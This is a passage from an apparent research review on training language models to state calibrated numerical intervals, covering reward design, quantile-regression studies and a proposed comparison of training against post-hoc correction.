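
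Besides adjusting the spread, the new reward made the best guesses more accurate, by about 8% on one of the molecular datasets compared with the squared-error reward. However, Park and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of task, using 6,000 examples with known answers for each kind of programming task, far more than most users have.

Other researchers have trained models to output quantiles directly. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025), a version of Mistral-7B had a calibration error of 0.04 to 0.07. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) describes a similar method for data such as Airbnb listings. Like Park and colleagues, these researchers trained models for particular prediction tasks. None of these studies taught a general-purpose model to state an interval in words for any numerical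 question.

The interval score would be a suitable reward for such training, because it is proper and the model's output doesn't affect which number it has to predict. Researchers could find out whether training adds anything to correction by using the same known answers for both methods, widening all the intervals to 95% coverage, and comparing their widths on subjects that neither method had used.
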